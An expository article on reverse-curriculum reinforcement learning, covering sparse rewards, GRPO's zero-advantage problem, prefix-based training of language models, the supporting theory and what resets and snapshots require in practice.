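# Reverse curricula: training that starts near a known solution and moves the start back

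## What a reverse curriculum is and what problem it solves

A reverse curriculum trains a machine learner first from situations close to success, then from situations further and further back, until it can do the whole task from the beginning. Researchers use it when a learner that starts from the beginning almost never succeeds, and so has little to learn from. They have applied it to robots, video games and, more recently, language models that work through mathematics problems.

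In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player must go down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach the first key. The game gives no reward before then. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They used a recording of a successful game to start their program a single jump away from the key. Once the program made that jump reliably, they started it halfway up the third ladder, then before the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the game's normal opening. Each move back added a short unfamiliar stretch before the part the program had already learned.

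### Learning from reward

Programs like this one learn by reinforcement, a formal kind of trial and error. At each moment the learner, or agent, is in some *state*, which here is the position of the player's figure, the skull and everything else in the room. It takes an *action*, such as a jump, and arrives in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. One attempt at the task, from its start state to its end, is an *episode* or *rollout*. Some steps bring a *reward*, which is a number, and the agent is trained to collect as much reward per episode as it can.

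*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a task by its states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the states where episodes begin and end. A reverse curriculum changes only where episodes begin. The trainer must therefore be able to *reset* the environment to a chosen state and must know some states worth choosing. These often come from a *demonstration*, a recorded path that ends in success.

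In the family of algorithms that matters most here, policy gradients, learning works as follows. After an episode, the algorithm shifts the network's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_t A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$. The factor $A$, the *advantage*, measures how much better the episode went than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the actions of that episode more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. If the advantage is zero, nothing changes.

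Learning therefore depends on some episodes going better than others. Many tasks have a *sparse reward*, 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so an agent that always fails gets the same reward for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt. Partial credit would separate the two, but it can teach the wrong thing. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) describe a robot arm that has to slide a ring down over a peg. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first.

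### Why a task that is almost never solved teaches nothing

For language models one can work out the loss exactly. A common algorithm for training them on mathematics is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and in the simplest case a *verifier*, a program that checks the final result, scores each answer 1 or 0. The group's own average then serves as the baseline:

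$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Some later versions leave out the division by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25, so before any division each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the eight long answers produce no update. The same happens when all eight succeed, though then the model has little left to learn.

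If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a useless group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, this is almost exactly $0.99^8$, or about 92%. At 10% it is 43%, and at 50% it is below 1%. Larger groups help but require more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. At that size, about 53% of groups are still useless when the success rate is 1%, and 94% are when it is 0.1%.

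The average success rate on a training set can hide how many groups of answers give no training signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a nine-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The model's mean success rate was 32.5%. If every problem had that success rate, 56% of two-answer groups would give no signal, but the measured share was 90%. The model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%, so few problems were near the average. In one training run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups gave no signal, mostly because every answer was wrong.

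*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. A weak model will fail more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that these failures cause poor performance, and the zero in the formula is better evidence.

Several fixes leave the training problems unchanged. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling new problems and discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. This avoids wasted updates, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it also discards the hard problems, so training drifts towards those of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead makes more attempts at the harder problems. That works as long as success isn't too rare. The first correct answer takes $1/p$ attempts on average, where $p$ is the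 success rate, so a success rate of one in ten thousand requires an average of ten thousand complete solutions.

Nie and colleagues change the baseline instead. They give every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so the update is no longer exactly zero. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 28.4% under their standard version of GRPO to 73.8%; with groups of eight, it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.8%. The change is clearly worth making for a model with some competence, but it offers much less on a problem far beyond the model. If all eight answers are wrong, the penalties push the model away from them, but the model still has no correct answer to learn from. Nie and colleagues prove that this push favours success on average, in proportion to $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$. But the gradient $\nabla p$ is $p$ times the average direction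 that favours correct answers, so it shrinks as the success rate falls.

A reverse curriculum raises $p$ directly. If a later starting point lifts the success rate on a problem from 1% to 30%, the share of useless groups of eight falls from 92% to about 6%, with the same algorithm, verifier and number of attempts.

### Starting later in a piece of text

The same vocabulary applies to language models. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the problem plus all the text written so far, and the action as the next *token*, a word or a fragment of one. An ordinary episode begins with only the problem. An episode that starts later also gives the model the first part of a correct solution, the *prefix*, and the model continues from there.

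If a solution has ten lines and the model is given the first nine, it only has to write the last one. If it is given eight, it has to write the last two, and so on until it is given only the question. The *prefix ratio* is the share of the solution that the trainer reveals, which runs from 1 (all of it) down to 0 (none).

Moving the start back by equal steps does not always add equal difficulty. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied problems on which a model's pass@512, the chance that at least one of 512 answers is correct, was close to zero. For five problems, it plotted accuracy against the length of the solution prefix the model was given. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix contained a decisive step, in one example a lemma of Erdős, and then jumped. On such problems the model can do much of the work but lacks one idea that it would hardly ever produce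 by itself.

### How it differs from its neighbours

The word "curriculum" more often means an ordering of whole problems from easy to hard. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, a children's game that begins with pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and grows by stages into full chess. Each stage is a different game, and the player has to transfer skills from one to the next. A reverse curriculum for chess would keep the full board and all the rules, and start from positions one move short of mate. The difference matters most when a hard problem has no easier version. Ordering by difficulty postpones such a problem, and the success rate may still be close to zero when training reaches it. Beliaev (2026) draws the same contrast in *Max Out GRPO Signal*. His method adjusts the difficulty of every problem by changing the length of its prefix, while other curricula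 select problems that already have the right difficulty.

Another way to use a demonstration is to train the agent to copy it. Behavioural cloning does this by making the recorded action more likely in each recorded state, and *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) does it for language models, token by token. In a reverse curriculum, the demonstration supplies starting points and the agent learns from the reward. Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) note in *Backplay* that their version needs only the recorded states, not the actions. Their agent can also outperform its demonstrator, because any route to the goal earns the reward, while an agent that copies faithfully repeats the demonstrator's mistakes.

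Setlur and colleagues give another reason to avoid imitation. When they fine-tuned a model on a small set of correct solutions before reinforcement learning, its accuracy on single attempts rose, but its answers soon lost their variety, and pass@64 dropped after about a hundred rounds of training. In their own method, the model reads the prefix and learns only from what it writes afterwards. Salimans and Chen concede, however, that imitation has the practical advantage of working without resets. Xi and colleagues combine imitation with a reverse curriculum by fine-tuning their models on demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning.

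The method most similar to a reverse curriculum uses the same recorded states in no particular order. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, saved 100 states from a person's play of *Montezuma's Revenge* and started each training episode from one of them at random. They reasoned that at least some would be close enough to a reward for random exploration to find it, and that the agent could gradually extend its reach from there. *DeepMimic* (2018) does the same with animated characters, which begin each episode at a random point in the movement they are learning. The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) lists this uniform sampling separately from curricula of start states.

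Choosing starting points at random wastes episodes. Early in training, many episodes begin too far back for the agent to earn any reward, and later many begin at points it has already mastered. Resnick and colleagues argue, from a simplified model, that the disadvantage of random starts grows with the distance to the goal. Salimans and Chen found that moving the start back gradually was "vitally important" for getting any benefit from their demonstration. For language models, the distinction between a reverse curriculum and random starts is less clear. Xi and colleagues first moved the start back in strict stages, which did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their final method, which they still call a reverse curriculum, mixes early and late starting points throughout training.

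### Easy missions and the last step first

One of the earliest examples that Narvekar and colleagues list is a robot at Osaka University that learned to shoot a ball into a goal. In *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Asada, Noda and colleagues gave the robot one camera, 319 coarse states describing how the ball and goal looked in the image, and a reward of 1 for scoring. At first they placed the simulated robot and ball anywhere on the field. In almost every attempt the robot ran over the boundary without scoring, and the learning had not converged after a week of computing.

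They then introduced "learning from easy missions". They had no demonstration to follow, so they used the size of the goal in the camera image as a rough measure of distance. The robot started from places where the goal looked large, then medium-sized, then small, moving to the next stage when its estimates of future reward had almost stopped changing. They trained the policy in simulation and then tested it almost 100 times on the real robot, which made about 60% of its shots, roughly 20% worse than in simulation.

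In one comparison, they kept the robot at the easy starting points throughout training. Its estimates of future reward ended only slightly below those from the full schedule and far above those from arbitrary starts. In this small task, most of the gain seems to have come from starting near the goal, and little from moving the start back. However, they compared sums of estimated values and did not count goals.

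Working backwards from the end is also the principle of *dynamic programming*, a classical method for planning a sequence of decisions. It rests on a relation between the value of a state and the value of the state that follows. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain result $s'$,

$$V(s) = \max_a \,[\, r(s,a) + V(s') \,].$$

The best action is obvious when the planner is right next to the goal. From one step further back, it only has to look one step ahead, because it has already computed the value of the next state. Florensa and colleagues say that value iteration, a standard algorithm that works this way, inspired their method. They also cite earlier work by Bagnell and colleagues, in which the learner works out what to do at the last time step, then at the one before it, and so on.

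A reverse curriculum resembles value iteration only in part. Value iteration requires a complete model of how actions change the world, and in its basic form it stores a separate value for every state. An agent in a reverse curriculum has to find each new step by trial and error, and it stores everything it learns in one network, where new learning can overwrite old. Florensa and colleagues guard against this by mixing in starting points from earlier in training. Salimans and Chen found that when their agent started from an earlier point in the game, it generally could not reach the exact later states of the recording from which it had practised. It reached similar states instead, and had to generalize what it had learned to them.

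## How much search it saves: the arithmetic and the guarantees

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a learner guesses each step correctly half the time, and it earns a reward only if all 20 are right. An attempt from the beginning succeeds with probability $0.5^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. If every attempt runs to full length, the first success takes about 21 million steps on average.

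With a correct solution to start from, the learner begins with 19 steps done and has to guess only the last, which takes two attempts on average. Once it knows step 20, it begins with 18 steps done, guesses step 19 and then plays step 20 correctly. Each stage adds only one unknown step, so each takes two attempts on average, and all twenty take about 40. Most of these attempts are also short, with about two of each length from 1 to 20, which makes about 420 steps in total.

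*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this argument. If a task has $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, a search from the beginning takes about $p^{-n}$ attempts. Working backwards replaces it with $n$ searches of about $1/p$ attempts each. When $p = 1/2$, going from 20 steps to 40 increases the forward search from about a million attempts to about a trillion, but the backward search only from about 40 to 80.

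A reverse curriculum saves attempts only when $p$ is fairly low. A learner that gets each of the 20 steps right 90% of the time already completes the whole task about once in eight attempts, whereas 20 separate stages would take about 22 attempts.

### Imperfect steps and longer strides

The example assumes that one success teaches a step for good. A real learner needs many, but this changes little: at 100 successes per stage, the curriculum takes about 4,000 attempts and 42,000 steps. Errors in the steps it has supposedly mastered matter more. If each of those succeeds 95% of the time, the last stage, with one new step and 19 old ones, succeeds with probability

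$$0.5 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.19.$$

A first success at that stage takes about five attempts instead of two, and the whole curriculum still takes only about 68 attempts and 830 steps. But a learner that performs each of the 20 steps with 95% accuracy completes the task only 36% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5% accuracy per step. On longer tasks, these errors make the number of attempts grow exponentially again. With 100 steps and 95% accuracy, the last stage succeeds about once in 320 attempts. In practice, accuracy can keep rising, since the learner also practices the later steps in every episode from an earlier start.

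Trainers rarely move the start back one step at a time. Xi and colleagues typically divided a solution into five or six stages. For the 20-step task, with perfect memory, longer strides require the following amounts of search.

| Stages | New steps per stage | Attempts per stage | Attempts in all | Steps in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 420 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 440 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 80 | 960 |
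| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 30,720 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

Moving back two steps at a time takes no more attempts than moving back one, and using five stages takes only twice as many. But the number of stages has to grow with the length of the task. Five stages over a 100-step task would leave 20 unknown steps in each, so each stage would need a million attempts.

### Why some authors call the cost linear and others quadratic

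Salimans and Chen tested the arithmetic on a toy problem, the blind cliff walk. The agent starts at one end of a row of $N$ positions, and the only reward is at the other end. One action moves it forward, and the other sends it over the cliff, so that it has to start again. The agent stores a separate rule for each position, so nothing it learns at one position helps it at another.

When every episode started at the beginning, the number of steps a standard policy-gradient learner needed to solve the walk with 95% probability grew exponentially with $N$. When episodes started from the states of a demonstration, moving gradually back from the end, it grew with the square of $N$. Both results are averages over 20 random seeds.

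Xi and colleagues cite this work but write that a model can learn $N$ reasoning steps in time "linear in N, rather than exponential". The wording goes back to OpenAI's announcement of the *Montezuma's Revenge* result in July 2018, in which Salimans and Chen also called the time linear. In their paper, five months later, they call it quadratic. The time is linear if you count attempts and quadratic if you count steps. If the 20-step task grows to 40 steps, the number of stages and of attempts doubles, but the total number of steps taken rises from 420 to 1,640, almost four times as many, because the attempts also get longer. A language model needs computing time for every token it writes, so the step count is the better guide to how much computing time training takes.

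Most of the saving comes from starting on the correct path, and much less comes from going through it in reverse order. Suppose the learner starts each attempt at one of the 20 positions at random. One time in twenty it lands just before the part it already knows, and half of those times it guesses the new step correctly. Each new step then takes at most about 40 attempts, so the whole task takes at most about 800. That is up to 20 times as many as in strict reverse order, but still far fewer than a million.

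These counts leave out the attempts needed to find the correct solution in the first place. If a person supplies the solution, the learner needs none. If the learner has to find it by its own sampling, as in the main experiments of Setlur and colleagues, the 20-step task still takes the full million attempts, and the curriculum saves only the attempts needed to find the solution again. Ordinary reinforcement learning may have to find a rare success many times before the policy changes much, whereas one recorded success gives the curriculum all 20 starting points.

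### Restarting where a good policy would go

The coin-flip example has one correct path and no distractions. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result. They begin with a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs more than $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. They point out that zero is close in size to the true gradient, which is tiny, but gives the agent no direction in which to change.

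Their remedy is to let the trainer start the agent in states drawn from a fixed distribution that the trainer chooses, called the *restart distribution* and written $\mu$. This requires much more than a single unbroken run through the environment, but less than full knowledge of how the environment works. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a policy that would choose better actions, on average, in the states the agent reaches after these restarts. It mixes a little of that policy into the current one and stops when the best available improvement is smaller than some $\varepsilon$. The number of rounds depends on $\varepsilon$ and the size of the largest reward, but not on the number of states.

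Since the agent trained from the restarts, its performance from the true beginning could still be poor. Kakade and Langford prove that it falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Here $d^*(s)$ is the share of time an optimal policy spends in state $s$ when it starts from the true beginning, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of restarts that begin in $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

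The guarantee for a reverse curriculum depends on the ratio. In the 20-step task, ignoring discounting, an optimal policy spends a twentieth of its time in each of the 20 states on the correct path. If the trainer also puts a twentieth of the restarts in each, the ratio is 1. If the trainer spreads the restarts evenly over all 1,048,575 partial sequences of guesses, right and wrong, the ratio is about 52,000 and the guarantee is almost worthless. If the restarts cover only the last ten states of the path, the ratio is infinite, because the agent never sees the first ten states, and it may play the second half perfectly but still fail from the beginning.

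So the theorem guarantees nothing when the start states miss the states that a good policy would visit. Kakade and Langford suggest that the trainer choose $\mu$ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go, and a successful demonstration provides such knowledge. They also warn that although an optimal policy does best from every state, a learner may be able to represent only some policies, and the best of those from the restart states may do badly from the true start.

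This result doesn't require a reverse order, since the restart distribution stays the same throughout. *Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) presents an algorithm that does work in reverse, learning a separate policy for each of $T$ time steps, beginning with the last. To learn the policy for step $t$, it draws states from a baseline distribution $\mu_t$, a rough indication of which states a good policy would be in at that time. It then picks the policy that earns the most reward on average when it chooses the action at step $t$ and the policies already fixed for the later steps choose the rest.

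For any comparison policy that the learner could represent, the result satisfies

$$V \ge V_{\mathrm{ref}} - T\varepsilon - T\,d(\mu, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

$V$ is the value of the learned policy from the true start, and $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the value of the comparison policy. In a task with one final reward, both can be read as success rates. Each stage may fall short of its best choice by $\varepsilon$, and $d$ measures how far the baseline distributions differ, on average, from the states that the comparison policy visits. With perfect baselines and 20 stages that each lose at most one percentage point, the whole task loses at most 20 points. If each stage loses five points, the bound allows a loss of 100 points and so guarantees nothing. This is pessimistic for the coin-flip task, where 95% accuracy per step still gives 36% success, but the bound has to cover every task of that length.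 The penalty for a poor baseline is also unavoidable in the worst case.

One of their small experiments shows the effect of the baseline. In a maze where different places look alike to the robot, they first used a baseline that treated all positions equally. The learned policy took 55 steps to reach the goal, summed over all starting cells. They then rebuilt the baseline from the states this policy visited and trained again, which reduced the total to 48. The best possible total for a robot with unlimited memory is 39.

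Langford's list of such results, *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, describes both guarantees as holding "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution", meaning a source that reveals which states an optimal policy visits. A demonstration is only a partial substitute because it records one route. In most reverse curricula, new learning can also overwrite old, which the backward algorithm prevents by keeping a separate policy for each step.

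### Guarantees for partly written solutions

Setlur and colleagues adapt this theory to language models. Their method, PrefixRL, trains a model on the original problems together with versions that include the first part of a correct solution. Their first theorem is that any policy that does as well as possible on the combined set also does as well as possible on the original problems. In this sense, the extra problems don't pull the model towards a policy that is good at finishing solutions but poor at beginning them.

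The theorem assumes that every prefix comes from a solution that earned the full reward, and that some policy the model can represent produces exactly those solutions, with certainty, when given only the problems. Such a policy scores 1 on every original problem, because it writes the correct solution, and 1 on every prefixed problem, because it completes the same solution. No policy can score above 1 on any problem, so any policy with the best total must score 1 on all of them, including the originals.

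The first assumption is weaker than it may sound, since it concerns only how the verifier scores the final answer. A solution with faulty intermediate steps and a correct final answer would satisfy it. The second is strong, because it means that some setting of the network's parameters solves the entire training set without error. If no such setting exists, the two kinds of problem can compete for the network's capacity, which is the danger Kakade and Langford described for limited learners. The theorem also concerns only the best policy, and training may stop well short of it.

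A second theorem covers the speed of learning. After $T$ updates, each based on $N$ sampled completions, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that produces the recorded solutions, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and the KL divergence measures how improbable those solutions are for the untrained model. The other square root is the error in estimating how good each action is. It depends on $|\mathcal F|$, the number of value functions the algorithm can choose from, and on $\delta$, the allowed chance that the bound fails.

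The bound depends on the logarithm of a solution's improbability. If the model found its own solutions within $R$ attempts per problem, the divergence is of the order of $\log R$. For the 20-step task, ordinary search needs about a million attempts, but the natural logarithm of 1,048,576 is only about 14, and it appears in the bound under a square root. If the untrained model could never write a given solution, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee disappears. A solution in a style very foreign to the model weakens the guarantee.

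This theorem needs more assumptions than the first. The available value functions must include the correct one for every policy that could arise, and the theorem applies to an idealized algorithm. The algorithm picks a point uniformly at random in a recorded solution, takes the solution's next token half the time and the model's choice otherwise, and then lets the model finish. It uses the results to estimate the value of each action. In practice, Setlur and colleagues use a fixed set of prefixes and a simpler update that doesn't estimate values separately. Because the idealized algorithm draws its starting points uniformly, the theorem supports starting from correct prefixes but doesn't show that reverse order is better than random order. They still describe the learning as running in reverse, because the model can benefit from an early start only once it knows how to finish from a later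 one.

The PrefixRL paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a worst case that generalizes the coin-flip task. A hidden string of $H$ binary digits earns a reward of 1, and every other string earns 0. Without the recorded solution, a learner can at best rule out one string per failed attempt. After $TN$ attempts, its chance of having seen any reward is at most $TN \cdot 2^{-H}$. With 20 digits and 1,000 attempts, that is about 0.1%. The number of attempts PrefixRL needs does not grow exponentially with $H$.

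The proof is sound, but the comparison is uneven because the recorded solution is the hidden string. A learner that copied it would solve the task at once, without reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows the value of having a solution, but showing the value of starting from parts of it would require a task on which copying fails.

### A task that copying does not teach

Amani and colleagues built such a task, the *chain of parities*. The input is a row of $L$ random bits, $X_1$ to $X_L$. For each one the model writes two bits. The first, $Y_i$, it may choose freely. The second must follow the rule

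$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} \oplus Y_i \oplus X_i, \qquad Z_0 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the input is 1, 0, 1 and the model chooses 0, 1, 1 for the free bits, then the other three must be 1, 0, 0. One mistake makes the answer wrong. The model does not know the rule and has to work it out from examples.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because an untrained model rarely produces a correct answer to reward. It has a one-in-two chance of guessing each $Z_i$, so a complete answer is correct on average once in $2^L$ attempts, or once in 65,536 for 16 input bits.

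Supervised fine-tuning fails for a different reason. To predict $Z_i$, the model has to discover which three of the many earlier bits determine it. Finding one or two of them doesn't help, because without the third the result still looks random. In a standard theoretical model of learning, the number of examples needed to find three such bits among $L$ grows roughly as $L^2$, so a training set that grows only in proportion to $L$ is eventually too small. Fine-tuning on such a set teaches the model the format of an answer but nothing about the rule, so reinforcement learning afterwards still starts from random guesses.

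Suppose the trainer now reveals everything except the last pair of bits. A guess is right half the time, and the model can try several endings to the same prefix. Two of them earn the reward, and they differ in both bits, so if $Y_L$ changes, $Z_L$ has to change too. This shows that $Y_L$ is one of the three relevant bits. A model that copies the recorded solution can't learn this by comparing endings, because the solution contains only one of the two. A number of examples roughly proportional to $L$ is then enough to find the other two relevant bits. The trainer can then hide the second-to-last pair as well, and so on back to the beginning.

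Amani and colleagues call this a simplified argument because the number of examples a real network needs depends on its design. The argument also concerns growth rates, so it can't show whether a particular training set is too small. Their experiment tested one case, with 16 input bits, 1,024 training examples and Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. A fully correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. All runs in the main comparison began with fine-tuning to teach the format.

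Ordinary reinforcement learning then stayed at a reward of 0.1, which meant the model had learned only the format. Amani and colleagues' method, AdaBack, adjusts how much of each solution is revealed according to the model's success, and it solved the task in under 700 iterations. With Xi and colleagues' mixed starting points, the model also learned, but it had reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. This ordering agrees with the coin-flip arithmetic, in which random starting points on the correct path avoid the exponential growth in attempts but take up to 20 times as many attempts as a strict reverse order. The size of the gap is specific to a task with many dependent steps. When Amani and colleagues compared the same two methods on school arithmetic, the mixed starting points did slightly better.

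## What must be in place first: resets, a route to the goal and a way to check success

The chain of parities meets all three requirements for a reverse curriculum. The trainer can start the model after any pair of bits, the rule behind the task supplies unlimited correct answers, and a short program checks the result. Most real tasks lack at least one of these, and finding that out before training wastes less effort than finding it out during training.

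### Returning to a chosen state

Resets are easiest in simulation. A game emulator can save the console's memory to a file and load it again, and a physics simulator can do the same with the positions and speeds of its objects. The trainer can also write a state directly into a simulator, but that state may be impossible. Florensa and colleagues point out that a small change to a robot arm's joint angles can move its hand a long way, perhaps into a neighbouring object. States that the simulator has passed through don't have this problem.

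For a language model that only writes text, a reset takes almost no time. The trainer puts the prefix after the problem, and the model reads it. Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process a given text in parallel but has to write one token at a time.

Resetting is harder once the model acts on a computer. As Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*, an agent in an early text-only task could backtrack by cutting off the end of its conversation, but that does not bring back a deleted file or remove an installed package. The trainer has to restore both the files and the memory of the running programs to the same moment. If only the files are restored, a program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists, and if only the program is restored, it continues with files that have changed since.

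The trainer can start an episode partway through the task in two ways. One is to replay the recorded actions from the beginning, which needs no special software but takes longer the further into the task the start is. The other is to save a snapshot of the whole environment and load it whenever an episode begins.

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares replaying steps with restoring snapshots for agents that operate phone and computer screens. On tasks the agent has partly mastered, its method uses a reverse curriculum along a recording of a successful run, with eight attempts from each starting point. On the simulated phone, replaying a ten-step opening eight times takes about 126 seconds, while restoring a snapshot eight times takes about 24.

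| Environment | Restoring a snapshot | Replaying actions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileGym (phone) | 2.97 s | 15.7 s for ten steps | Chai and colleagues |
| CUA-Gym-Hub (computer use) | 3.21 s | 11.3 s for ten steps | Chai and colleagues |
| Code repair, E2B sandbox | 0.42 s | 14.2 s | Dong and colleagues |
| Code repair, DeltaBox | 0.002 s | 14.2 s | Dong and colleagues |

Repeating earlier actions takes about half of the 14.2 seconds, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes takes most of the rest. DeltaBox is much faster because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the code-repair runs that Dong and colleagues measured, one step changed about 12% of the programs' memory and 0.005% of the files.

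Even slow snapshots can add little to training time. In *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), saving a code-repair environment took 1.9 seconds, but an average attempt lasted 182 seconds, so four snapshots per attempt added about 4% to the time.

Replay would also preserve the main saving. In the 20-step coin-flip task, 40 attempts take 800 steps with replay and 420 without it, while a search from the beginning takes about 21 million. The greater danger is that the replay ends in a different state. Chai and colleagues warn that pages load at varying speeds and that animations can change the effect of a click. If each replayed action has its recorded effect 99% of the time, a 50-step replay reaches the recorded state only 61% of the time. When it doesn't, the agent practises from a state that nobody has shown to lead to success.

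### What a snapshot can miss

The proofs by He and colleagues assume that a restored state has the same probabilities for what happens next as the original, though the outcome may still differ between attempts.

Restoring a snapshot may not bring back the same state if something outside the snapshot has changed. Chai and colleagues save the browser's memory along with the files, but they have to close its network connections when they restore it. They compare the screen and the task's score before and after a restore, but caution that a match does not prove the two states are identical, particularly when outside services are involved. For example, if an agent has placed an order with a web shop, restoring the agent's computer does not cancel the order on the shop's server. To reset the order too, the trainer would have to run a copy of the shop inside the snapshot.

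Another option is to restrict the environment so that its state is easy to save. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires every command of a coding agent to finish before the agent's next turn and forbids background processes. Everything that lasts between turns is then on disk, so *SPROUT* saves only the changes to the disk and starts a fresh virtual machine from them. The drawback is that the agent cannot leave a server running while it works on something else.

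The learner can have hidden state too. Salimans and Chen trained a network with a memory of earlier moments in the game. If it began halfway through with an empty memory, it would be in a situation that never occurs in normal play. So they first ran the network through the recorded actions from just before the starting point, and left those actions out of the training update. A language-model agent's memory is mainly its conversation, which Liu and colleagues store with each disk snapshot. They save only between turns, because partway through a turn the model has issued commands whose results it has not yet received.

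Liu and colleagues used their snapshots to train Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. It solved 84.3% of the tasks in a hard version of SWE-bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, compared with 74.5% after standard GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time. Their method resumes the model's own attempts at points the model chooses, so it is not a reverse curriculum. It also uses test results to guide some of the new attempts, so the higher score can't be attributed to the resets alone.

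### One goal state or a whole route

Some tasks have no recorded solution, but the trainer knows what a finished task looks like. Florensa and colleagues show that this can be enough, under three assumptions:

1. The trainer can place the agent in any start state at the beginning of every episode.
2. The trainer knows at least one state in which the task is complete.
3. Random actions have some chance of leading from the goal to every relevant start state, and from every such start state to the goal.

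The third assumption is that the goal and the start states belong to one *communicating class*, a term from probability theory for a set of states that can all be reached from one another. The task is solvable because the robot can get from the start states to the goal. Because it can also get from the goal to the start states, the trainer can find new starting points by moving the robot at random from the goal, so the method doesn't need a demonstration.

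Irreversible actions break the third assumption. Suppose a robot has to crack an egg into a bowl. The known goal state is a yolk in the bowl and an empty shell beside it. From there the robot can push the bowl, drop the shell or stir the yolk, but it cannot make the egg whole again. A curriculum that grows outwards from this goal would only practise with broken eggs and never reach the real start.

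A recording of someone cracking an egg removes the difficulty, because it runs forwards and includes states in which the egg is still whole. The trainer can load the moment just before the crack, then an earlier one, and so on. The trainer knows from the recording that the goal can be reached from each of these states, so there is no need to find them by working backwards from the goal. The first assumption, that the trainer can reset to a chosen state, must still hold. A simulator can reload the whole egg, but in a real kitchen every episode uses up an egg.

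Accidental breakage is less serious. If a robot has to move a glass across a table, the glass is intact at both the start and the goal, so the third assumption can hold even though the robot may break the glass on the way. Random movements will produce some useless starting points with a broken glass, but Florensa and colleagues' method drops those from which the agent almost never succeeds. A more practical worry is that "some chance" may be tiny. If a ring fits tightly on a peg, random movements might lift it off so rarely that the starting points hardly spread away from the goal.

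Ordinary text generation always violates the third assumption, because each action adds a token and none removes one. This isn't a problem if the trainer has a complete solution, since every earlier state is a prefix of that text. But if the trainer has only a final answer, such as "42", a verifier can use it to check the model's output, but it doesn't provide any partial solutions to start from.

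### Where the solutions come from

People can supply solutions without being experts. Salimans and Chen describe themselves as novices at *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Training data for school mathematics and similar subjects often include worked solutions, but these need checking. In the survey *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite one sample of database-query problems in which 62% had annotation errors.

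A stronger model can also provide the route. Chai and colleagues took their recordings from Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra and kept only those that passed a success check. They began with 128 phone tasks for training and kept 83 after using the stronger model to test which were feasible. A curriculum built this way covers only tasks that some existing model can do.

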